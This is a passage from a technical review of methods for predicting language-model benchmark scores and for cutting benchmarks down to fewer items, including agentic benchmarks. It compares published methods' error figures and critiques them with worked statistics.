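The reported median error includes the scores on the five benchmarks, counted as predictions with zero error. With 84 models, five benchmarks can supply up to 420 of the 2,604 known scores, or 16%. At that maximum, the reported median would be only about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores that BenchPress had to predict.

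The exact choice of five also seems to matter little. A search through all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks found one with an error of 4.47 points, hardly better than the original 4.55. That set replaces MATH-500 and AIME 2026 with a customer-service test from τ²-bench and MathArena Apex 2025, another set of competition problems.

### Newly released models

In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models released between DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each model, they used only the scores of older models and one, five or ten of its own scores, picked at random. The typical model's median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

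The last figure is misleading because the known scores again count as zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so with ten known, ten of its errors are zero and the median is the smallest of the other 11. The typical model in this test has 34 scores, and its median with ten known is only about the 30th percentile of the errors on its predicted scores. Models with many scores give a better idea of the gain.

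| Model | Scores in the table | Error with one known | With five | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For the three models with more than 60 scores, going from five known scores to ten lowers the error by about a point. Going from one to five lowers it much more. A buyer who wants a rough picture of a new model should therefore get at least a handful of scores, but shouldn't expect ten to bring the error below three points.

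### Large misses and missing scores

The median error doesn't show how bad the worst predictions are. BenchPress can give each prediction an interval that should contain the true score 90% of the time. These intervals are typically 27 points wide, so a prediction of 70% would have an interval of about 56% to 84%. Leading models' scores often differ by much less than 27 points.

All these tests also use published scores. Developers are more likely to publish results that make a model look good, so unpublished scores may be lower than BenchPress predicts, and testing it on hidden published scores can't reveal this. Helm and colleagues likewise note that the choice of benchmarks for a model depends on its developer, release date and expected performance.

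Many of the published scores come from the models' developers. One passage of the BenchPress paper puts the share at about four in five, while another implies about half. Developers can choose favourable settings, and BenchPress doesn't correct for that. It predicts the score that would probably be published, which may differ from what a buyer would get by running every model the same way.

### Tests on other data

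Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated their main test on three other tables. The median error was 4.4 points on their own August 2026 update of their table, which has 129 models and 253 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points on both a table built from HELM and one built from Every Eval Ever, the community store of results. The prediction added little on HELM, because guessing each benchmark's median score already gave an error of 4.1 points. The gain was much larger on Every Eval Ever, where the same guess was off by 7.0 points.

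Helm and colleagues prepared the scores in the same way and tested a similar method on smaller tables from these two sources. They excluded all models from the target model's developer, so that the method couldn't rely on closely related models. With half of the scores, the average error was 10.5 points for 93 models on HELM and 9.6 points for 45 models on Every Eval Ever. With only ten models and a fifth of the scores, the errors rose to 20.8 and 14.4 points. These averages are means, which reflect large misses that medians leave out, so they don't contradict the lower medians.

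They also found that the text of a model's answers contains information that its scores lack. Their method compares what different models wrote in reply to similar questions, finds the five most similar to the target and averages their scores. Combining this with the score-based method reduced the error on Every Eval Ever from 9.6 to 6.9 points. On HELM, the error fell only from 10.5 to 10.0, which could be chance.

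The most serious challenge to the probe sets comes from Smola, who used an earlier BenchPress table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, with about a third of the scores filled in. Smola chose benchmarks using nine-tenths of the models, predicted scores for the remaining tenth, and measured the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that they explain. An $R^2$ of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing each benchmark's average, and a negative value means they are worse.

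| Table | $R^2$ expected with five chosen benchmarks | $R^2$ on new models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects, no missing scores | 0.921 | 0.920 |
| Early BenchPress table | 0.756 | −0.085 |

The expected value assumes that the correlations between benchmarks are known exactly, which is nearly true for the complete table. In the BenchPress table, too few models had been run on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations accurately, and the five chosen benchmarks predicted new models' scores worse than the averages did. None of the six selection methods that Smola tried was significantly better than picking benchmarks at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had found that their chosen benchmarks clearly beat random ones, but they tested this on the same models they had used to choose the benchmarks.

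Smola's result is good reason to treat the published probe sets as reasonable selections, not as five benchmarks proven to predict the rest unusually well. It doesn't show that BenchPress fails, because Smola's predictor is a plain linear regression, the table was smaller than the later one, $R^2$ penalises large misses heavily, and many of the held-out models had scores on only some of the chosen five.

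More flexible predictors may do better on such sparse tables. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to fill gaps in over a million artificial tables, none containing benchmark scores. With 15 chosen benchmarks, the network explained more of the variation than a standard regression method on the early BenchPress table, but less on the much fuller table of MMLU subjects. Smola had tried an earlier network of this kind and found it far worse than the linear predictor.

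### When to trust a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for what makes a score easy to predict, partly by removing information from the table and checking whether the prediction error rose. Eight factors had a clear effect.

| About the benchmark | About the model |
|---|---|
| Many models have scores on it | Many of its scores are known |
| Another benchmark correlates with it at 0.85 or more | Another model's scores correlate with its own at 0.95 or more |
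| Models' scores on it are close together | It is a reasoning model |
| | It has high scores in general |
| | The table contains fairly recent models |

Removing all the benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference, so a mathematics score is about as easy to predict without other mathematics scores. This fits the finding that correlations between categories are nearly as strong as those within them. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that predictions became much worse for models stronger than the ones already tested, which is consistent with the need for a similar model.

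When all models score alike on a benchmark, their scores are easy to predict, but neither the predicted scores nor the real ones would help anyone choose a model.

BenchPress combines such factors into a reliability estimate for each prediction. It also compares its prediction with those of other versions and 12 other methods, because a score is probably hard to predict when good methods disagree on it. A small neural network learns from hidden scores how these signals relate to the size of the error, and gives each new prediction a risk value.

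When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the 20% of predictions with the lowest risk, the median error fell from 4.6 to 1.8 points. It was 3.1 points when they kept the lowest-risk 60%. An evaluator could accept the low-risk predictions and run the benchmarks with high risk values.

BenchPress uses the same risk values to calculate the 90% intervals. It divides the error on each of the other hidden scores by that score's risk value and finds the number that 90% of these ratios don't exceed. It then multiplies a new prediction's risk by that number, so if the number is 3, a prediction with a risk of 4.5 gets an interval that extends 13.5 points on either side. The intervals should contain the true score 90% of the time on average, but only if new cases resemble the old ones, so this rate may not hold for a model unlike any in the table.

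A new model's score on a benchmark becomes easier to predict as more models take it, but remains quite uncertain even after many have. In a test on 23 benchmarks, an interval meant to contain the true score 80% of the time was typically 32 points wide with scores from only five models and 23 points wide with scores from 20.

### What a prediction can't reveal

BenchPress assumes that a model resembles others with similar scores. If a model is good at science and mathematics but unusually bad at finding details in long documents, a probe set of science and mathematics tests will make BenchPress predict much too high a score on a long-document test. MRCR v1, which tests models on long documents, and a suite of safety tests are among the benchmarks least correlated with any other. Their highest correlations with another benchmark are 0.68 and 0.62, respectively, compared with 0.97 for the median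 benchmark.

Even the 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the highest of many correlations, some of which come from only five models. If a benchmark shared five models with each of 40 unrelated benchmarks, two or three of them would correlate with it by chance at 0.85 or more in either direction.

Leaked test questions are another problem that only running the benchmark can reveal. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test because the questions were in its training data, while its other scores predict 70%. The prediction alone gives no sign of the leak. After running the test, an evaluator could compare the two figures, but a ten-point gap is well within BenchPress's usual 90% interval. If the leaked test belongs to the probe set, its inflated score also raises the predictions for other benchmarks.

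Widespread use of the same probe set would make this more likely, since developers would have more reason to train for those few tests. Smola warns of this risk and recommends running the full set of benchmarks from time to time.

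## How can a benchmark be cut to fewer questions?

An evaluator who wants a measured score instead of a prediction from other benchmarks can run part of the benchmark. The simplest way is to pick items at random. If a model would get a share *p* of all the items right, its score on *n* random ones has a standard error (the typical distance from the full score) of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

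For a model that gets 70% right, this gives:

| Random items | Standard error, in points | 95% of samples fall within |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 9.0 points |
| 400 | 2.3 | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The size of the full benchmark hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Drawing the $n$ questions from a finite benchmark of $N$ multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1-n/N}$, which is 0.996 for 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions and 0.71 for half of any benchmark.

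Papers on shortened benchmarks usually report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the estimated score and the full-benchmark score. For random sampling it is about 0.8 times the standard error, so 100 items should give about 3.7 points. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) measured 3.45 points with 100 random MMLU questions in *DISCO*, and a more sophisticated method has to beat that figure.

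Early work on the models of the time showed that simple sampling could greatly reduce the computation a benchmark needs. Running HELM took more than 4,000 GPU hours per model. In *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM needed its variety of datasets but had far more questions in each than it needed. They randomly sampled nearly equal numbers of questions from each part of a test. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, this could cut computation 100-fold with little loss in the reliability of the rankings.

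The standard error describes only how far a sample's score may be from the full benchmark's. The benchmark may itself have an odd mix of items, which a random sample reproduces. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied four benchmarks with 8 to 14 models each. Items were far more alike in which models answered them correctly than chance would produce. Giving some items more weight than others changed scores by up to 10% and ranks by up to five places.

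### Comparing two models on the same items

Comparing two models is more precise if both answer the same items, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Suppose model A would score 70% and model B 73%, and their results differ on 15% of items.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 64% | 6% |
| A wrong | 9% | 21% |

Only the 6% and the 9% affect the gap. If *d* is the share of items with different outcomes and *g* is the gap, the standard error of the gap is

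$$\sqrt{\frac{d-g^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.03^2}{1{,}000}}$$

or 1.2 points with 1,000 items. If each model had its own random 1,000 items, it would be 2.0 points. The three-point gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors in the first case and only 1.5 in the second. Separate samples would need about 2,700 items each to match the precision of 1,000 shared ones.

The gain from testing the models on the same items depends on how similar their mistakes are. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on about 41% of items and there would be no gain.

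### Adjusting for the difficulty of the sample

Earlier models' results show which items are hard, and an evaluator can use this to correct for a sample that happens to be too easy or too hard. Survey statisticians call the method regression estimation. It has four steps:

1. For every item *i* in the benchmark, make a prediction $x_i$ from earlier models' results. The simplest is the share of earlier models that got the item right.
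2. Pick *n* items at random and run the new model on them, recording $y_i$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Fit a straight line to the sampled items, with *y* as the outcome and *x* as the predictor. Call its slope *b*.
4. Correct the new model's average for the difference between the sample and the full benchmark:

$$\hat{Y} = \bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + b\,(\bar{x}_{\text{all}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sample}})$$

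Suppose the new model gets 75% on the sample. Earlier models averaged 68% on the same questions but 64% on the whole benchmark, so the sample is easier than the whole. If the slope is 0.9, the estimate is 75 + 0.9 × (64 − 68), or 71.4%.

If the predictions correlate with the new model's outcomes at *r*, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$(1-r^2)\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

With *r* = 0.6, the variance is 64% of what it would otherwise be, so 64 items do the work of 100.

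| Correlation between prediction and outcome | Items needed to match 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

The high correlations at the bottom of the table are hard to reach, because nobody can fully predict whether a model will get a single question right. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a benchmark and a 45% chance in the other half. Even someone who knew these chances exactly would predict its outcomes with a correlation of only 0.55.

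The method is also fairly safe because the items are picked at random. If the predictions are bad, the estimate is still about as accurate as the plain average, apart from a small error in fitting the slope. Most of the methods below choose items deliberately. They can need far fewer items, but they can also bias the score of a model that differs from the earlier ones.

### Representative items

If every model that passes one item also passes another, running both is a waste. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, used this to pick a few items that each stand in for many others:

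1. Run at least ten earlier models on the whole benchmark and record how much probability each gives to the right answer on each item.
2. Convert the probabilities to logits, then correlate every pair of items across the models.
3. Choose a set of items, the anchor points, so that the other items correlate as strongly as possible with their closest anchor. The algorithm minimises the sum of one minus these correlations.
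4. Run a new model on the anchor points only, and average its probabilities of the right answer, weighting each anchor by the share of the benchmark it represents.

If three anchors represent 50%, 30% and 20% of a benchmark and a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to their correct answers, its score is 0.69.

Vivek and colleagues tested the method on six language-classification tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. Using 1 to 30 questions, it ranked the combinations better than random sampling did. In one example, they used 30 anchors to predict a model's answers to the other 842 questions in a film-review sentiment test, and 92% of the predictions matched the model's actual answers. The tasks are easy by present standards. Vivek and colleagues meant the method for quick checks during development, not as a replacement for full benchmarks.

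### Item response theory

Anchor points need a separate record of every model on every item. Item response theory summarises that record with a few numbers per item. Applied to single items instead of whole benchmarks, the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives the chance that model *i* passes item *j* as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is the slope, here called the item's discrimination.

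Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used a version in which ability can have several dimensions. They fitted it to the results of earlier models, sorted the items into clusters with similar parameters, and kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster. After running a new model on these items, they estimated its ability and used the formula to predict its chance of passing each item it had not run. One estimate of its full score is then

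$$\hat{Z}_{\text{IRT}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{run}} y_i + \sum_{\text{not run}} \hat{P}_i\right)$$

This resembles the regression estimate, but an error in the fitted curves biases it, and running more items may not remove the bias. Polo and colleagues therefore averaged it with the plain score on the chosen items. The plain score gets the weight

$$\lambda = \frac{B^2}{\sigma^2/n + B^2}$$

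where *B* is the estimated bias of the first estimate and $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of the plain score. With 100 random items, a variance of 0.21 per item and a bias of 3 points, the plain score gets 30% of the weight. With 1,000 items, it gets 81%.

Scores estimated from 100 MMLU items were off by about 2 points on average, and by more than 4 points for only one of 99 models. Polo and colleagues got similar accuracy with 600 of the 29,000 items in the first Open LLM Leaderboard and 1,000 of the 10,000 in a light version of HELM.

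*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on the same leaderboard data and got less favourable results. It fitted the method to 300 older models, then predicted the total scores of the 95 newest.

| Items run, out of 28,659 | Random sample | Item response theory alone | Combined with plain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (0.25%) | 4.2 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| 143 (0.5%) | 2.7 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
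| 287 (1%) | 2.1 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| 573 (2%) | 1.4 | 8.1 | 2.5 |

The figures are mean absolute errors in points. Item response theory alone did not become more accurate with more items, which is consistent with its errors coming from bias. The combined estimate was more accurate than random sampling only in the smallest sample. Bean and colleagues let each method choose items from all six benchmarks together, while Polo and colleagues took a fixed number from each, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

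Another likely reason is that 300 models are too few to estimate the parameters of so many items. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) used more than 5,000 models in *metabench*. They cut the six benchmarks from 28,632 items to less than 3% of that number, about 143 per benchmark. For each benchmark, they drew many random sets of items and kept the one that best predicted the full scores of models they had set aside. They used item response theory to estimate a model's ability from its answers, and predicted its full score from that ability and the percentage it got right.

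The root-mean-square error of *metabench* averaged 1.24% across individual benchmarks and was 0.58% on the total score. By comparison, a random sample of 143 items has a standard error of 3.8 points at 70% accuracy. *metabench* probably predicts scores this well partly because the leaderboard contains many near-copies, and a fine-tuned model is easy to predict from others with the same parent. Few newer benchmarks have item-level results from close to 5,000 models.

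*Beyond Outcomes* (2026) describes several other methods of searching for a good set of questions. One, EssenceBench, repeatedly combines and alters promising sets in imitation of natural selection. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, it can make a benchmark up to 20 times smaller. Another, TailoredBench, picks different questions for each model.

### Adaptive testing

An item that every strong model passes reveals little about a strong model, but may be useful for a weak one. Computerised exams for people therefore choose each question according to the answers so far, and Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do the same for language models. They measure an item's usefulness by its Fisher information:

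$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\bigl(1-P_j(\theta)\bigr)$$

An item provides the most information when its difficulty matches the model's ability, so that the chance of passing is 50%. At that point, an item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information. The same item would provide 0.10 if it were two units too hard. A well-matched item with a discrimination of 2 would provide a full unit. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 items with one unit each would reduce it to about 0.2.

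The test runs as a loop:

1. Start from an initial estimate of ability and give the model the most informative item.
2. Mark the answer and update the estimate, keeping the items' parameters fixed.
3. Find the unused item with the most information at the new estimate and give it to the model.
4. Stop after a set number of items, or once the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues estimated the items' parameters from 102 models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They then tracked six other models through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. To test whether scores on one benchmark carry over to another, they compared each version's rank on two benchmarks of the same ability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The figures are the average difference between the two ranks, so lower is better.

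| Items | Random items, percentage right | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the gain came from replacing the percentage right with estimated ability, which gives more weight to items that separate models well. Choosing items adaptively mattered more for stability. With 100 items, a measure of how much scores varied from one saved version to the next was 19.8 for random items scored by percentage right, 17.8 for random items scored by estimated ability, and 6.1 for the adaptive test. With as many items as *metabench*, the adaptive test had almost the same rank distance (8.6 against 8.7) but a much steadier score (5.5 against 17.9).

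The adaptive test also avoids most faulty questions. A wrong answer key makes strong models fail as often as weak ones, so the question gets a low discrimination score and the test rarely picks it. Among 100 MMLU questions, the adaptive test included 0.01 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample.

The number of questions can also vary. Hofmann and colleagues needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through to reach the same precision for one model on HellaSwag, which asks how a described event continues.

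These results come from models still in training, the largest with 65 billion parameters. An adaptive test also has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. Its result is an ability on an abstract scale, which evaluators must convert before comparing it with published percentages. Two models also answer different items, so an evaluator can't just count the items on which they differ. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same procedure to safety tests.

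### Items on which models disagree

Rubinstein and colleagues select the items on which earlier models disagree most, arguing that a short test doesn't need to represent the whole benchmark. An item that all models answer alike can't be used to distinguish them. To measure disagreement on an item, they take the highest probability that any earlier model gives each answer option and add these up. The total is 1 if the models all give the same probabilities, and 2 if some are certain of one answer and the rest are certain of another. They also divide by the number of options, which doesn't change the order of items with the same number of options.

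Such items aren't typical, so a model's percentage correct on them would be a poor estimate of its full score. DISCO instead records the probabilities that the new model gives to every option on the chosen items, which it calls the model's signature. It compresses the signature with principal components, then predicts the full score with a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The random forest is trained on earlier models whose full scores are known.

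Rubinstein and colleagues used 424 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested the method on the newest tenth of them, with 100 items per benchmark. The figures are mean absolute errors in points. In WinoGrande, the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Random items, percentage right | Random items, signature | Most disputed items, signature |
|---|---|---|---|
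| MMLU | 3.45 | 1.81 | 1.07 |
| HellaSwag | 2.85 | 1.36 | 1.01 |
| WinoGrande | 3.60 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| ARC | 2.61 | 1.72 | 1.47 |

On all four benchmarks, most of the improvement came from the signature rather than the choice of items. An evaluator who already has a random sample of answers can therefore get much of the improvement without running anything new, if enough earlier models have answered the same items.

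DISCO needs many earlier models to work well. With 382 of them, its predicted ranking on MMLU had a Spearman correlation of 0.987 with the true one. The correlation was still 0.969 with 100 models but fell to 0.844 with 30, which is worse than the 0.916 from marking 100 random questions. DISCO also needs the probability of each answer option, so it doesn't work for translation, summaries or other freely written answers.

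### Without earlier models' results

Scales++, a method by Bean and colleagues, chooses items by their content, so it can be used on a new benchmark that has no results from earlier models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rates every item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of social sciences. The method reduces the 16 ratings to three dimensions, sorts the items into clusters and runs the new model on one item from each cluster. It estimates the full score by combining a weighted average of the results on these items with a prediction from curves that relate the model's results to the ratings.

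With 72 items from the leaderboard, the error was 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for a random sample. By 573 items, both methods had an error of 1.4 points.

The ratings cost far more than the items they save. Rating 28,659 items on 16 demands takes 458,544 calls to GPT-4o. An evaluator could instead run 72 more random items per model, which lowers the error to 2.7 points, less than that of Scales++ with 72 items. If all calls cost the same, as Bean and colleagues assume, the money spent on ratings would pay for these extra items on more than 6,000 models. A cheaper version, Scales++ Lite, replaces GPT-4o with a small neural network that rates the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes. Its errors were 3.6, 2.4, 2.3 and 1.5 points at the four sample sizes, so it clearly beat random sampling only at the smallest size, though it may also have done so at the second smallest.

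The evidence for Scales++ is stronger on HLE, for which no public item-level results were available. Bean and colleagues ran six models on the full benchmark, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, Scales++ had an error of 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, tries to detect redundant questions from what happens inside a model. It uses sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active for any one input. If most of a benchmark's questions activate the same features, the benchmark is probably redundant. The measure is

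$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

where *F* is the number of features that the whole benchmark activates and $c_n$ is the average share of them that *n* random questions activate. It is high when a few questions soon cover most of the features and when the benchmark has few features for its size.

The Qwen team compared this with a direct measure of redundancy, which is how quickly random samples of questions reproduce the full ranking of 26 partly trained models. Across 17 benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the two was about 0.85. Both measures tend to be higher for larger benchmarks, which could explain some of the agreement but not all of it, since GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, came out as more redundant than a corrected version of MMLU with 3,000.

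The features also show which benchmarks overlap. MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K does, but GSM8K activates only 10% of those that MATH does. Because MATH leaves 37% of GSM8K's features uncovered, the overlap doesn't fully support the team's suggestion that a collection with MATH could safely drop GSM8K. The redundancy measure is more useful for estimating how far a benchmark could shrink, though it doesn't identify which questions to keep.

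### Agentic benchmarks

Shortening saves the most money on agentic benchmarks, because each task can cost dollars instead of fractions of a cent, but these benchmarks have few tasks to cut. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives costs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where the median run of a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost $163 and the most expensive run of GAIA cost $2,829. Running one agent on seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks cost about $800.

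Ndzomga's rule is to keep tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents have solved. It is based on item response theory, in which a task provides the most information when the chance of solving it is 50%. The rule does not require fitting curves, which helps when most of the benchmarks have results from only 13 to 38 agents.

The table compares the resulting rankings with those from the full benchmarks. The figures are averages over several tests in which Ndzomga held out single agents, whole scaffolds or newer agents. The random samples had the same number of tasks.

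| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks kept | Spearman, 30–70% rule | Spearman, random: average (worst) | Median saving per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 (0.96) | – |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 (0.87) | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 (0.70) | $95 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.70) | $39 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 (0.71) | $10 |
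| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 (0.59) | $44 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 (0.54) | $189 |

The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. It clearly beat the average random sample on the last three benchmarks and barely beat it on the first four. Ndzomga rejects random sampling because an evaluator draws only one sample and might get a bad one. That risk is real, but the worst results in the table are the lowest of several hundred draws, so few evaluators would get a sample that bad. The savings assume that every task costs the same.

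The correlations are also inflated because the short test is part of the full one and both use the same runs, so any luck on the chosen tasks counts in both scores. If every result on the short SWE-bench Verified were a coin toss, scores on 21 tasks would still correlate with scores on all 50 at about √(21/50), or 0.65. The overlap hardly matters when 100 items represent 14,000, because the same calculation gives 0.08. For agentic benchmarks, new runs of the chosen tasks would give a fairer test.

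Exact scores were much harder to recover than rankings. With the best method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but only 65% for agents with a new scaffold. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the actual one, fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Ndzomga therefore advises publishing only rankings from a shortened test.

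The rule also requires running five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, or about 15 for stable results. If fewer than a tenth of the tasks fall in the 30–70% band, Ndzomga suggests widening the band to 15–85% at most. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four of its 65 tasks in the band, and the rule failed there. Choosing the hardest tasks did worst of all the methods.

Even benchmarks that test the same kind of work differ greatly in how far they can be cut. *cua-speedrun* (2026) shortens four benchmarks for agents that operate a computer. For each one, it looks for the smallest set of tasks that consistently preserves the ranking of agents, choosing tasks so that the agents' scores on the set are distributed much as they are on the full benchmark. It keeps 50 of OSWorld's 295 tasks, 26 of CUA-World's 143 and 38 of MyPCBench's 184, but 52 of OSWorld2's 63.

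*Evaluating More with Less* (2026) borrows its methods from software testing, where engineers often run only some of a program's tests after each change. Its most striking result is for DeepSeek V3.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of bug-fixing tasks in several programming languages. Running 60 of the 296 tasks cut the cost from $114 to $20 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the rate on the full set. This single result is weak evidence, because 60 random tasks would come that close about one time in nine. The paper also tries to find failures early so that developers can study them. Having a language model judge how hard each task was and running the hardest first worked better for that purpose.

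Evaluators can also save money without dropping any tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent partway through a task when further steps are unlikely to change the result, and predicts the outcome from the steps so far. It can use the reference answer and records of other agents attempting the same task, which an agent would not have in real use.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) presents a method for helping a buyer find an accurate agent that costs less than a set amount to use. This doesn't require a full ranking, so the method runs evaluations one at a time to search for a suitable agent. The paper judges the choice by whether the agent is really affordable and whether the data can distinguish its accuracy from that of the best affordable rival.

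## Do shortened benchmarks work on new models?

Most methods for shortening a benchmark use earlier models' results to choose the items or interpret the answers. But people most want to test new models, which may be stronger than the earlier ones or built differently. Polo and colleagues warned that choosing items by clustering earlier models' results can be unreliable, though it works well in some settings.

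### Similar models and stronger ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. Seven benchmarks came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, six from a light version of HELM and five from GLUE, an older set of language-classification tasks. The last was ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Each benchmark had full results for at least 83 models.

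They divided the models into source models, whose full results a method could use, and target models, whose scores the method had to estimate from 50 items. In one experiment, a random three-quarters of the models were sources and the rest were targets, so the two groups were similar. In the other, the weakest half were sources and the strongest 30% were targets. They ran each experiment 100 times.

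One very simple method they introduced picks 50 items at random, then fits a regression across the source models to predict a model's full score from its answers to those items. This differs from regression estimation, which fits a line across items for one new model.

The table gives the average error in points for six of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
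|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression across models | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression across models | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On similar models, the simple regression reduced the error of the plain average by an average of 37% across the benchmarks. The combined estimate from *tinyBenchmarks*, which selects its items carefully, reduced it by 30%. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets of items raised the reduction only to 42%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning how a few answers relate to the full score, and little from the choice of items.

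On stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average, and running 200 items instead of 50 hardly reduced it. The *tinyBenchmarks* estimate was much more accurate than the regression, but no more accurate than the plain average.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a form of regression estimation, was the only method that beat the plain average on stronger models. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced error by only 12.6% on average, about as much as adding 15 random items would. With 200 items the reduction was 2.3%, partly because several benchmarks have fewer than 600 items, so the random sample already included a large share of each.

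On stronger models, a plain average of 100 random items beat every method that used 50, with an error of 3.1 points against 4.0 for AIPW. On similar models, the simple regression with 50 items did better than the plain average of 100, with an error of 2.9 points against 3.3. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also say that a plain average of twice as many items beats every method on similar models, but their own average errors don't support this.

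### Why the predictions fail

A regression fitted across the source models pulls its predictions towards their average score. Suppose their full scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a score on the chosen items typically differs from the full score by 5 points. Half of the variation in the short scores is then noise, so the best regression's prediction is only half as far from 50% as the short score.

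For models similar to the source models, this lowers the typical error from 5 points to 3.5. But for a new model with a true score of 80%, the regression will predict 65%, even though the model will get about 80% on the chosen items.

Some methods can't predict a score higher than the best source model's. DISCO, which Rubinstein and colleagues built on the items that earlier models disagree about, has this limit because it uses a random forest, which averages the source models' known scores.

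Methods based on item response theory have a related problem. If every source model failed an item, the results show that the item is hard for those models but not how hard. It might be slightly too hard for them, far too hard, or marked with a wrong answer key. A stronger model may do better on these items, but the source models' results don't show which ones.

AIPW avoids the worst of this problem because, like other regression estimates, it stays close to the plain average when the source models are poor predictors of the new model.

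A new model can also be hard to predict because it fails on different items, even if it is no stronger. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured the similarity of two models as

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

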